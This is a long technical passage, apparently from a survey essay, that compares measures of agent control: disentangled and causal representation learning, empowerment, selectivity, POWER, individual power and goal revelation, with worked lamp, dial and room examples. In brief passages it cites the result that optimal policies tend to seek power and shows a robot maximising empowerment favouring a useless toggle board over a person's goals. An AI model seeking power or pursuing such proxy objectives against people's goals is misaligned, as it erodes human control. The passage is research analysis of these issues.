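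For example, suppose the brightnesses of two lamps vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. We can convert each brightness to a standard Gaussian scale, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1, then rotate the pair of numbers by 45 degrees and convert both results back to the scale from 0 to 1. Rotating two independent standard Gaussian variables gives two more, so the new numbers are also independent and uniform. Brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.84 become 0.24 and 0.76, and dimming only the second lamp to 0.5 moves both new numbers to 0.5. Each new number therefore depends on both lamps, yet the new numbers pass every statistical test that the true brightnesses pass, and a decoder can rebuild each photograph from them.

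*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that such a scrambling exists for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Every scrambled feature responds to every true factor almost everywhere. More photographs can't show which description is the true one, because both predict the same photographs with the same frequencies.

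Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. The theorem applies to arbitrary data. They acknowledge that real images may have structure that favours the right description, but anyone designing a method to use that structure has to assume what it is.

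Extra information about each observation can also help distinguish between causal explanations that fit the observations equally well. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), a preprint, credits recent progress to such auxiliary variables, for example labels. An agent can label each observation with the action it has just taken.

### What interventions add

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, a group that includes Yoshua Bengio, worked out what a learner can recover from interventions. They write an observation as $x = g(z)$, where $z$ is the list of true factors and $g$ turns them into an image. Their main theorem has three assumptions:

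- No two settings of the factors produce the same image, and $g$ is a polynomial of finite degree whose terms all leave separate traces in the image.
- The factors can vary in every direction, at least within some small region. They may be correlated, or cause one another in any pattern.
- For each factor, there is a set of images in which an intervention holds that factor at one value while the others keep varying in every direction.

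The first step of the proof uses only reconstruction. Suppose there is one factor and $g$ has degree two, so that images depend on $z$ and $z^2$. A learned decoder of the same degree uses a feature $\hat z$ and its square $\hat z^2$. The decoder must produce the same images as $g$, so $\hat z^2$ can have at most degree two in $z$. If $\hat z$ had degree two, its square would have degree four, so $\hat z$ must be a multiple of $z$ plus a constant. With several factors, the same reasoning gives $\hat z = Az + c$, where the matrix $A$ may still mix the factors.

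The interventions remove the mixing. The learner looks for a feature $\hat z_k$ that stays constant throughout the images in which $z_i$ is constant. From the first part of the proof,

$$\hat z_k = e\,z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j z_j + b.$$

The other factors vary in every direction, so $\hat z_k$ can stay constant only if every $a_j$ is zero. This leaves $\hat z_k = e\,z_i + b$, the true factor in different units and with a different zero point. The learner doesn't need to know which factor the experimenter held fixed, or its value.

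The learner still cannot determine the order, units or zero points of the factors, or undo any mixing among factors that nobody intervened on. If an intervention is weaker and only reduces the influence of a factor's usual causes, the learner may be able to separate the factors into blocks but not to separate those within a block. If $g$ is not a polynomial, Ahuja and colleagues need many fixed values per factor instead of one, and they recover each factor only approximately and up to a reversible distortion.

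Their experiments fit this pattern. With polynomial data, one intervention per factor raised the average correlation between true and learned factors from 60–80% to at least 95%. They also used images of two balls, where $g$ is not a polynomial. The table gives the average correlation for three ways of generating the balls' positions.

| Values at which each factor was held | Independent positions | Linear dependence | Nonlinear dependence |
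|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 43% | 35% |
| 3 | 72% | 74% | 65% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% | 77% |
| 9 | 88% | 85% | 81% |

Pressing a button usually changes a factor from its present value rather than holding it at one value across many scenes. But an agent sees the same scene before and after it acts, and Ahuja and colleagues note that such before-and-after pairs contain much more information than separate collections of images.

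Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues make use of this in a method they call Action-Controllable Factorization. It compares what happens after an action with what happens when the agent does nothing. Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. Suppose the power changes by itself in 5% of steps and the colour, independently, in 5%, and that pressing the power switch raises the first figure to 95%. The event "power changes, colour doesn't" has a probability of $0.95 \times 0.95$ with the press and $0.05 \times 0.95$ without it, a ratio of 19. For "both change" the ratio is

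$$\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{0.05\times 0.05} = 19$$

as well. The colour cancels out, so a feature that predicts the ratio has to track the power.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that this identifies the controllable factors, up to their order and a reversible transformation of each, if every factor responds to some action and the learned model attributes each action's effect to at most one feature. They conjecture that training produces such models. On pixel versions of three small games, their method's features matched the known factors better than the features from three other methods did.

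In DoorKey, the hardest of the games, in which the agent needs a key to open a door, the best-matching feature accounted for an average of only 57% of the variation in a factor. Removing the term that compares actions with doing nothing lowered this to 51%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Removing the term for predicting the next state lowered it to 20%. The results therefore provide weaker support for comparing actions with doing nothing, the method's central idea, than for the method as a whole.

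### A switch, a box and the weather

Methods that look for separate controls can go wrong when the separate parts of the world don't match the separate things an agent can do. Three simple cases show how.

In the first case, a switch always changes a lamp. As with the cup and the coffee, selectivity favours merging the two into one feature, which no longer shows that the switch causes the lamp to change. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues doesn't apply because the switch and the lamp always match, so they never vary in different directions.

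An agent that can only press the switch cannot tell whether the switch and the lamp are one factor or two, or which influences the other. More kinds of action would let it find out. If it can also unscrew the bulb, it finds that it can darken the lamp without moving the switch, and that moving the switch then has no effect on the lamp. This shows that the two are separate factors and that the switch influences the lamp.

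The second case is a box that moves only when the agent does. A push moves both, but the agent can then step back to where it was, so that only the box has changed position. Like the switch in the 4 by 4 grid, the box is independently controllable only over a long enough horizon, here two steps. If the box were strapped to the agent's back, it would not be independently controllable over any horizon.

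The game Taxi, in which a passenger can move only inside the taxi, has a similar structure. Driving with a passenger on board changes both positions at once, which violates the condition that each action affects only one factor. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' method still found features for the passenger's position and did better than the alternatives. The taxi also drives empty, so the data include cases in which its position changes and the passenger's doesn't. In practice, a learner doesn't seem to need strict independence in every state.

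The weather is the third case, and acting cannot help a method isolate it. Training only on selectivity doesn't reward the encoder for representing the weather. Adding a reconstruction term forces the encoder to record it, but the encoder can still mix it with other things the agent doesn't control, such as the time of day. In DoorKey, for example, the door's position varies from game to game and the agent can't change it. The method failed to recover one of the door's two coordinates.

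Factors that an agent doesn't control can change the effects of its actions. Rain makes a path slippery, and an agent has to know where a door is to open it. Such factors can also be causes themselves. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, gives the example of the moon, which causes the tides although nobody can move it. Saying that the moon causes the tides is a claim about what would happen to them if someone could move it. A complete list of what an agent can control would therefore leave out some causes.

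### Changes that touch few mechanisms

A different assumption covers all three cases. Bernhard Schölkopf and others set it out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) under the name of sparse mechanism shift. They describe the world as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes:

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{causes of } x_i).$$

The hypothesis is that a small change in conditions usually alters only a few of these mechanisms. It limits how many mechanisms change, whereas selectivity limits how many variables end up different.

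For example, a slightly unreliable lamp might light nine times in ten when its switch is on and never when it is off. The switch is on half the time in one month and nine-tenths of the time in the next. Described in causal order, from switch to lamp, the data show one change: the switch is on more often, but the lamp responds to it as before. Described in the reverse order, the same data show two changes. The lamp is lit 81% of the time instead of 45%, and the probability that the switch is on when the lamp is dark rises from 9% to 47%. Because the causal order needs fewer changes, the hypothesis favours the switch as the cause, even though nobody has run an experiment.

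*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) turns this comparison into a score that identifies the whole causal structure with high probability, provided the hypothesis holds. Such a method can also learn from changes that no agent made. If a rainy season changes how often it rains but not how slippery a wet path is, the learner can infer something about the weather by comparing seasons. The dam that scored badly on selectivity also fits the hypothesis, because opening it changes one mechanism, the position of the gate, and the thousand effects in the valley follow from mechanisms that stay the same.

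Yoshua Bengio and others connected this idea with agents in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019). They argued that if agents can usually change only one or a few high-level variables at a time, the changes they cause should look small in the right representation. Independently controllable factors are a stricter version of this idea, in which the consequences must also be narrow.

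The hypothesis describes a tendency, so it can have exceptions. If someone had rewired the lamp in the same month as the switch came into heavier use, both mechanisms would have changed whichever one we treated as the cause, and counting changes would not have shown which causal order was right. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), a preprint, allows for exceptions by giving each mechanism its own probability of changing between settings. The model's prior favors small probabilities, but the data can override it.

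### Two lamps and a dial

The following example, which is not from any of these papers, involves two rooms. The first has two lamps, each with a button that flips it between on and off. The second has a dial with four positions in a circle, which a person can turn one position clockwise or anticlockwise. In both rooms the person can also do nothing.

In one step, the person in the first room can flip the left lamp, flip the right lamp or leave both alone. The person in the second room can turn the dial either way or leave it. Each can bring about three outcomes and so has an empowerment of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. In two steps, either person can reach all four states of the room, which gives 2 bits. Longer horizons don't increase this, so empowerment is the same in both rooms at every horizon.

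Selectivity might seem certain to tell them apart, since the first room has two separate controls and the second has one. But an encoder could label the dial's positions 00, 01, 11 and 10, in clockwise order. Neighbouring labels differ in exactly one digit, including the last and the first, so every turn changes one digit and leaves the other alone. A policy that can see the dial can then control each digit separately:

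| Position of the dial | To change only the first digit | To change only the second digit |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | anticlockwise, to 10 | clockwise, to 01 |
| 01 | clockwise, to 11 | anticlockwise, to 00 |
| 11 | anticlockwise, to 01 | clockwise, to 10 |
| 10 | clockwise, to 00 | anticlockwise, to 11 |

Both policies have a selectivity of 1 everywhere, so the dial now seems to be two independent switches. No score based only on which states the agent can move between can rule out this description, because the four states are connected in the same way in both rooms.

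The difference appears only if each action must have the same effect in every state. The left button always flips the left lamp, but a clockwise turn changes the second digit at 00 and the first digit at 01. No other way of labeling the dial's positions with two binary digits would fix this, because an action that always flipped the same digit would return the dial to its starting position after two uses, while two clockwise turns take it to the opposite side. Under this requirement, the dial has to be a single factor with four values.

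Requiring uniform effects also excludes some sensible descriptions. In FourRooms, another game that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues used, "forward" changes the agent's horizontal or vertical position depending on which way it faces. Their method allows an action to affect different factors in different states. A comparison method that assumes a single sparse pattern of effects in every state had trouble converging on this game. A learner with the uniformity requirement may therefore miss ordinary coordinates such as horizontal and vertical position, though dropping the requirement may lead it to represent a single dial as two factors.

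The two rooms also show how the measures differ. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can bring about, regardless of how they are organised. Selectivity is higher when effects are narrower, however much choice they give the agent. A dial with 1,024 positions and an ordinary lamp can both have a selectivity of 1, although over a long horizon the dial gives 10 bits of empowerment and the lamp gives 1 bit. Neither measure reflects how much the outcomes matter, so a lamp switch and a power station switch can get the same score on both.

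### Using causal structure to explore

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, try to combine control with causal structure during training. Their agent first learns to predict the next state from all variables and actions together. It then learns a mask, a table of ones and zeros that marks which variables and actions affect which parts of the next state. An exploration policy seeks situations in which the masked model gives more empowerment than the full one, and the data it collects improve the mask. When the agent later learns a task, it gets a bonus for visiting situations that the full model predicts better than the masked one, in case the mask has left out a real effect.

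The tests covered six environments, with four random starts for each experiment. In a simulated chemistry task, the learner had to find which objects influence the colours of which others. Existing methods were already close to perfect when the patterns of influence were simple. With the densest pattern, adding empowerment-driven exploration raised the share of true links found from 92% to 97% for one existing method and from 79% to 90% for another.

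These gains are evidence that choosing where to explore helps to uncover causal links, but weaker evidence that empowerment is the reason. To simplify training, Cao and colleagues optimise only one part of their objective, the difference between the two models' predictions. The resulting policy directs the agent to places where the predictions differ most, but they may differ because the mask is wrong, not because the agent has much control there. Cao and colleagues also say that their method doesn't explicitly separate different kinds of behaviour, which was the purpose of the controllable factors.

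### Does causal learning increase empowerment?

Gopnik claims more generally that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that an agent that increases its empowerment arrives at a more accurate causal model. She starts from the account of causation behind Pearl's interventions and argues that empowerment depends on the same kind of relation, between variation in actions and variation in outcomes. An agent seeking control would therefore look for causal relations and ignore random noise such as television static, which can captivate an agent that seeks only novelty.

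The first half of the claim is nearly right. Finding the one working button among a hundred raised empowerment. But new knowledge doesn't always raise it. Learning that the moon causes the tides doesn't increase the empowerment of someone whose actions the tides don't affect. The second half has more exceptions. An agent can increase its empowerment by walking from a corner to the centre of a room, without learning anything. It can also have the full 2 bits in the room with the dial while believing the dial is two switches.

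Yiu, Allen, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) concede in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that existing formalisms don't fully capture the link between empowerment and causal learning. Theories of causal learning treat interventions as coming from outside the learner's model, although real experimenters use their models to choose what to try. Research on empowerment usually treats it as a property of the places an agent could go, and rarely considers that the agent's own model could improve. They also note that an ordinary action is not always an ideal intervention, for instance because it may affect the outcome other than through the variable it is meant to change.

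Some of the evidence comes from 1970s studies in which experimenters tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months kicked to make it move, and in this kind of experiment they kept kicking even when they only glanced at the result. In related work, babies smiled and cooed when their actions consistently had an effect, but not when the same effect occurred regardless of what they did.

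Yiu and colleagues tested older children and adults with three imaginary machines that turn one star into another. The first always produced stars of the same size, the second produced a size that matched the slot the person used, and the third produced random sizes. Only the second combined control with variety. When asked to make a star smaller than any they had seen, 46% of the 80 children and 81% of the 120 adults chose the right slot on this machine. The researchers put chance at 33%. In a second study, one machine let people control size and another let them control brightness, and each varied the other property at random. About 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine when they wanted to make things bigger.

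These results show that people notice which features of a machine they can control and use that knowledge, but not that they value control for its own sake, because anyone who has to make a particular object will pick a machine that can make it reliably. Asking people which machine they would keep for play comes closer to testing whether they value control itself. Most adults (59%) still chose the machine that combined control with variety, but children chose all three machines about equally often.

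## Influence compared with the ability to reach goals

In everyday speech, powerful people are those who can get what they want, or whatever they might come to want. Empowerment and selectivity do not take into account what an agent wants. A rival family of measures is based on how well an agent would do at each of a range of possible goals.

### Average success over many rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent each possible goal by a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can obtain from state $s$. Averaging it over a probability distribution of reward functions tells us how well an agent could do if it drew its goal at random. Their measure, POWER, is an adjusted version of this average:

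$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into a weighted average of later rewards, so the result doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three small cases, which we can picture as three lamps that are currently off. The first is broken and stays off. The second has a button that lights it for one step, after which it always goes out. The third has an ordinary switch. The reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

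With the broken lamp, the agent gets the reward for "off" at every step, which is 1/2 on average. With the switch, it can keep the lamp in whichever state has the higher reward, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. With the push button, an agent that prefers light can have it only every other step, so POWER is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right).$$

| Lamp | Empowerment, any horizon | POWER with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
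|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Push button | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| Switch | 1 bit | 0.67 |

The push button and the switch have the same empowerment because the agent can use either one to decide whether the lamp is on at the final step. The push button has lower POWER because it can't keep the lamp lit.

The broken lamp has a POWER of 0.5 even though it gives the agent no choice. In the preprint *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) objects that POWER mixes control with luck. If the rewards for the broken lamp all lay between 0.9 and 1, its POWER would be about 0.95, but its empowerment would still be 0 bits.

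POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards. A distribution that rewards only the broken lamp gives that lamp the highest possible score. Someone raised this problem after a short talk that Turner, under his username TurnTrout, published on the forum LessWrong: a sample of strange enough goals could make an agent that shuts itself off look powerful. Turner replied that in a finite world one can treat all states alike, by drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The paper also has a result for other distributions. If one takes any bounded distribution and reassigns its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting distributions give the switch at least as much POWER as the push button. (This result is a step towards the paper's main theorem, that optimal policies tend to seek power.)

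### The horizon objection

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon, which can determine the result. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd. This would also happen to someone who can walk from a hall into either of two rooms but must return to the hall at the next step. Empowerment in the hall is 1 bit for odd horizons and 0 bits for even ones, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. POWER does converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

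One reply is to combine many horizons. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), a preprint, adds up the capacities for all horizons up to the end of an episode, giving longer horizons less weight. In the hall, this sum would level off because the later terms shrink. The designer still has to choose how quickly the weights decrease.

POWER has a similar parameter, $\gamma$, but Turner and colleagues can take its value from the agent they are studying. Like empowerment, POWER distinguishes less between states when the agent looks far ahead. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. On the open 11 by 11 grid, an agent that cares enough about the distant future will walk to the best cell from anywhere. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell therefore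 approaches the average of the largest of 121 random rewards, which is $121/122 \approx 0.992$.

In another of their examples, an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one, and no choice of horizon solves the problem. For example, two restaurants might each offer soup or salad, then fish or pasta. The first always serves fish after soup and pasta after salad, while the second lets diners combine the courses as they like. If the state is the dish on the table, a diner in either restaurant can bring about two outcomes after one step and two after two steps. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit at both horizons in both restaurants, even though only the second can serve salad and then fish.

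POWER distinguishes the restaurants. With $\gamma = 0.5$, random rewards for each dish and a main course that remains forever once served, POWER is 0.617 for the fixed menus and 0.667 for the free choice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could also distinguish them if the output were the whole trajectory. The fixed menus allow two possible meals and the free choice allows four, so this version would give 1 bit and 2 bits. The objection therefore applies to the original definition of empowerment, but not to every measure based on channel capacity.

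POWER also has a weakness, because it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. In his talk, Turner imagines someone facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. There might be a bizarre sequence of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it. The optimal policy would then begin with those twitches, so the person's POWER would be high. The paper suggests replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Empowerment calculated from the true probabilities has the same weakness, as in the example of the hundred buttons.

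### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a preprint, propose a measure for people, who often fail to find the best policy. A goal is a set of states in which the person would be satisfied, such as all the states in which a lamp is on. The person's capability for goal $g$ is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise it is

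$$C_h(s,g) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h(s',g)\big],$$

where $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. Repeating this step by step gives the discounted probability of attaining the goal. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a goal that a person is certain to attain in exactly three steps has a capability of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The expectation depends on a model of what the person would do if they had that goal. The model can include mistakes, and it also has to take account of what other people and any robot would do.

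Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of this recursion from axioms. For example, capability must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and it can depend only on the probabilities of what happens. Several formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham describe choosing the simplest one as pragmatic.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

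$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Here the axioms determine the formula, apart from its units and the exponent $\zeta$. In words, they require the following:

- Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to, and raising any of them raises power.
- A goal for which two states give the same capability doesn't affect which state ranks higher.
- Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing.
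- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change the ranking of states.
- Power over two unconnected situations adds up.

A person who can be sure of reaching any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, like an agent with $k$ outcomes to choose from. Preferring reliable goals requires $\zeta > 1$, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With $\zeta = 2$, two certain goals give 1 bit, whereas four goals with a 50% chance each give $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. With $\zeta = 1$, both would give 1 bit.

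This measure requires a list of goals but not a value for each, because it doesn't matter which goals the capabilities belong to. It also can't distinguish the push button from the switch if the only goals are "on" and "off", because a goal counts as attained as soon as the person reaches it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an exponent of 2, both lamps score $\log_2(1 + 0.81) \approx 0.86$ bits. A goal such as "the lamp stays lit for three steps" would separate them, but someone has to add it to the list of goals.

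### From attaining goals to revealing them

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, one of whom is Heitzig, connect individual power with empowerment through a third quantity. Suppose a person has one of $N$ goals, all equally likely as far as an observer knows. The observer watches the trajectory $\xi$ and tries to work out the goal $G$. Goal revelation is the information the trajectory provides:

$$\text{Rev}(s) = I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G) - H(G \mid \xi, s).$$

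It can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits, and it is 0 if the person would behave the same way whatever the goal. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, it is at most 1 bit.

The main result is a chain of inequalities:

$$B(s) \;\le\; \text{Rev}(s) \;\le\; I(A_h \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}_h(s).$$

The directed information from the person's actual actions to the trajectory is at most the person's empowerment, in the version that allows feedback and counts whole trajectories. It is at least $B(s)$, which depends on individual power.

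The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways a person could act. The person's actual behaviour, averaged over the possible goals, is one of those ways, so it can't carry more information than the maximum.

For the middle inequality, the key fact is that a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Anything the trajectory reveals about the goal must have come through them. The total directed information splits into two parts:

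$$I(A_h \to \xi \mid s) = \text{Rev}(s) + I(A_h \to \xi \mid G, s).$$

The second part comes from variation in the person's actions that the goal doesn't explain, for instance when they are experimenting. This part is never negative, and it is zero for someone whose goal and observations together determine every action.

The first inequality comes from a guessing game. The observer names whichever goal the trajectory satisfies, and is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Suppose the guess is wrong with probability $e$. A standard result, Fano's inequality, limits the observer's remaining uncertainty to $h(e)$ bits about whether the guess is wrong, plus $e\log_2(N-1)$ bits about which other goal is the right one. (Here $h(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$.) Setting $c = 2^{I_h(s)}/N$, which is at most the average probability of success, gives

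$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(1-c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

or 0 if $c$ is no better than the $1/N$ of a random guess. With four goals, a 90% chance of attaining each, no discounting and $\zeta = 1$, the floor is $2 - 0.469 - 0.158 \approx 1.37$ bits. It rises with individual power and reaches $\log_2 N$ when the person is certain to attain every goal.

### Why individual power can exceed empowerment

The chain contains the floor rather than individual power, which can exceed empowerment even though both are in bits. For example, the faulty pair of buttons lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, so a person who wants a particular lamp gets it 90% of the time. With $\zeta = 1$ and no discounting, individual power is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9) \approx 0.85$ bits, but the capacity of the buttons is 0.531 bits. The floor is $1 - h(0.1) = 0.531$ bits, so all four quantities in the chain are equal here.

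Individual power is higher because it adds up the chances of success, whereas information also falls with the uncertainty that the failures cause. Heitzig and Potham prove that this happens generally for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, if each outcome is a goal and $\zeta = 1$. Let $C_o$ be the highest probability that any action gives to outcome $o$, and let $Z$ be the sum of these values, so that individual power is $\log_2 Z$. The numbers $q_o = C_o/Z$ add up to 1 and can serve as a set of probabilities. No action gives an outcome a probability above $C_o = Zq_o$, so for every action

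$$\sum_o p(o \mid a)\log_2\frac{p(o \mid a)}{q_o} \le \log_2 Z.$$

The mutual information between actions and outcomes is at most the average of the left side, however often the person takes each action, so the capacity is at most $\log_2 Z$. The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes. With the faulty buttons, someone who presses the wrong one half the time gets the lamp they want only half the time, so their individual power is 0 bits. Empowerment is still 0.531 bits because it doesn't depend on the person's skill.

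Individual power can also be high when a person has no influence at all. For example, a person watching an automatic slide show of four pictures with no controls has an empowerment of 0 bits. But they will eventually see whichever picture they want to see, so without discounting, the four goals give 2 bits of individual power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that no trajectory satisfies two goals. One way to meet this requirement is to count only the first goal the person reaches. The slide show then satisfies only the goal of seeing the opening picture, and individual power drops to 0 bits.

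### A board of toggles and a swapped interface

Each quantity in the chain can be high while the one to its left is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for empowerment with a three-step example in which a person wants to enter one of four rooms. The person also has a board of seven toggles unrelated to these goals. A robot can either let the toggles work and block the doors, or open the doors and freeze the toggles.

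With the toggles working, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step. These eight distinct options give $8^3 = 512$ trajectories over three steps, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

| | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
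|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles work, doors blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors open, toggles frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximized empowerment would choose the board, and adding toggles or steps would widen the gap without limit. The board also has more empowerment under the original definition, which uses only the final state instead of the whole trajectory. It has 64 reachable patterns (6 bits), while the open doors lead to five final positions (2.32 bits).

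A goal-based measure can also rank the board above the open doors if it doesn't specify which goals matter. Suppose we calculate POWER by drawing an independent random reward for each state, as Turner suggested in his talk. Given unlimited time, the board has 128 patterns, so its POWER approaches $128/129 \approx 0.99$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, while that of the open doors approaches only $5/6 \approx 0.83$. The advantage of individual power in this example therefore comes from the list of four goals.

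Goal revelation fails in a different way. In another example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. Otherwise, it produces a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the interface's two outputs, a person who acts as before always gets the wrong goal or the failure. The observer can still infer the intended goal from the wrong one, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the chance of success falls from 90% to zero. The floor also falls, from 0.531 bits to 0.

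As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge, Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan had already made a one-step version of this observation in 2022. Randomly rearranging the keys of an interface leaves the mutual information between the user's commands and the next state unchanged. To address this, they added a second information term, assuming that people give more erratic commands through an interface they find unintuitive. Skill discovery doesn't need such a fix, because the agent makes up its own skill labels and loses nothing when they are swapped.

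Real goals often overlap, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor that allows for this. It needs only two numbers, which one could estimate from records of people using a system. One is the probability $p$ that a person attains the goal they are pursuing. The other is the average share $q$ of all listed goals that a trajectory satisfies, intended or not. Revelation is then at least

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

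If people succeed 80% of the time and a typical trajectory satisfies 20% of the goals, the floor is 1.2 bits. The floor is still above zero, at 0.32 bits, if people never succeed and a typical trajectory satisfies 20% of the goals by accident. Anyone using the floor to monitor a system would therefore also have to check the success rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this number because that would corrupt the measurement.

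### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and the swapped interface are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, linked by random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to attain the current goal.

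Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits per state, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Average individual power was 1.228 bits, about twice the empowerment. The observer started with $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of uncertainty about the goal. Of this, 1.687 bits remained because the outcomes were unreliable and 0.138 bits because two goals sometimes required the same action.

Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor were highest in the same state in 41.8%. The 41.8% figure also applies to individual power, which ranks these states in the same order as the floor. Two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison with a coin flip suggests. The misses were also small, since the state with the highest floor had, on average, more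 revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment.

This agreement is probably close to the best one could expect, because every outcome was a goal, which ruled out cases like the toggle board, and no interface was swapped. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation used single choices with random probabilities, so it gives little evidence of how often the measures would conflict in a real building or on a real computer. According to the preprint, Claude, a language model, carried out the derivations and wrote the code. The counts for the toggle board are easy to confirm by hand, but the simulation needs an independent check.

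### Choosing goals and choosing sensors

Empowerment needs no list of goals, and its defenders can reply that the result in the toggle example depends on which goals are listed. Suppose the toggles control the stops of an organ, and a musician might want any of the 63 other patterns within reach. If we add those patterns to the list, the board gives $\log_2 63 \approx 5.98$ bits of individual power without discounting, and the open doors give 2 bits. Individual power, like empowerment, is then higher for the board. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a different list gives different numbers, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking". They hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about people in general.

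Oberman describes a way to compare states without a list or distribution. One state counts as more powerful than another only if it allows at least as high a value for every possible reward. This avoids the arbitrary choices but leaves many pairs unranked, such as a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can travel. The board and the open doors are unranked too, because someone might care only about the toggles. POWER gives every state a number by averaging over rewards, but that average depends on the disputed assumptions.

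Individual power also depends on a model of the person. In the swapped-interface example, success falls to zero only because the person keeps acting as before. If the model assumed they knew about the swap, they would use the controls the other way round and succeed 90% of the time. With a wrong model, the measured power could therefore be too high for a bad interface or too low for a good one.

With a good model, however, one can detect problems that empowerment misses. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses from a menu and sometimes picks the wrong item. Suppose the person is 21 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. With 20 items, they get what they want 52.5% of the time, and their individual power is 2.46 bits (with $\zeta = 2$). With 100 items, they succeed only 17.5% of the time, and their individual power falls to 1.61 bits. Empowerment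 rises from 4.32 to 6.64 bits because it ignores the person's mistakes.

An accurate estimate of how often an agent succeeds may not show that its success depends on someone else's goodwill. Oberman considers a person who follows an adviser's suggestions, say, 30% of the time and otherwise does the task they value. If the adviser always recommends that task, the person always does it, but they could guarantee it only 70% of the time if the adviser turned against them. Oberman therefore defines a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, whereas capability assumes that the robot follows its actual policy.

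Empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, but the designer must still decide what the agent senses. If the sensor output includes only the person's location, the toggle board has 0 bits of empowerment and the open doors still have 3.70 bits. Choosing that sensor means deciding in advance that only the rooms matter, not the toggles.

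## Training an agent to maximise its own empowerment

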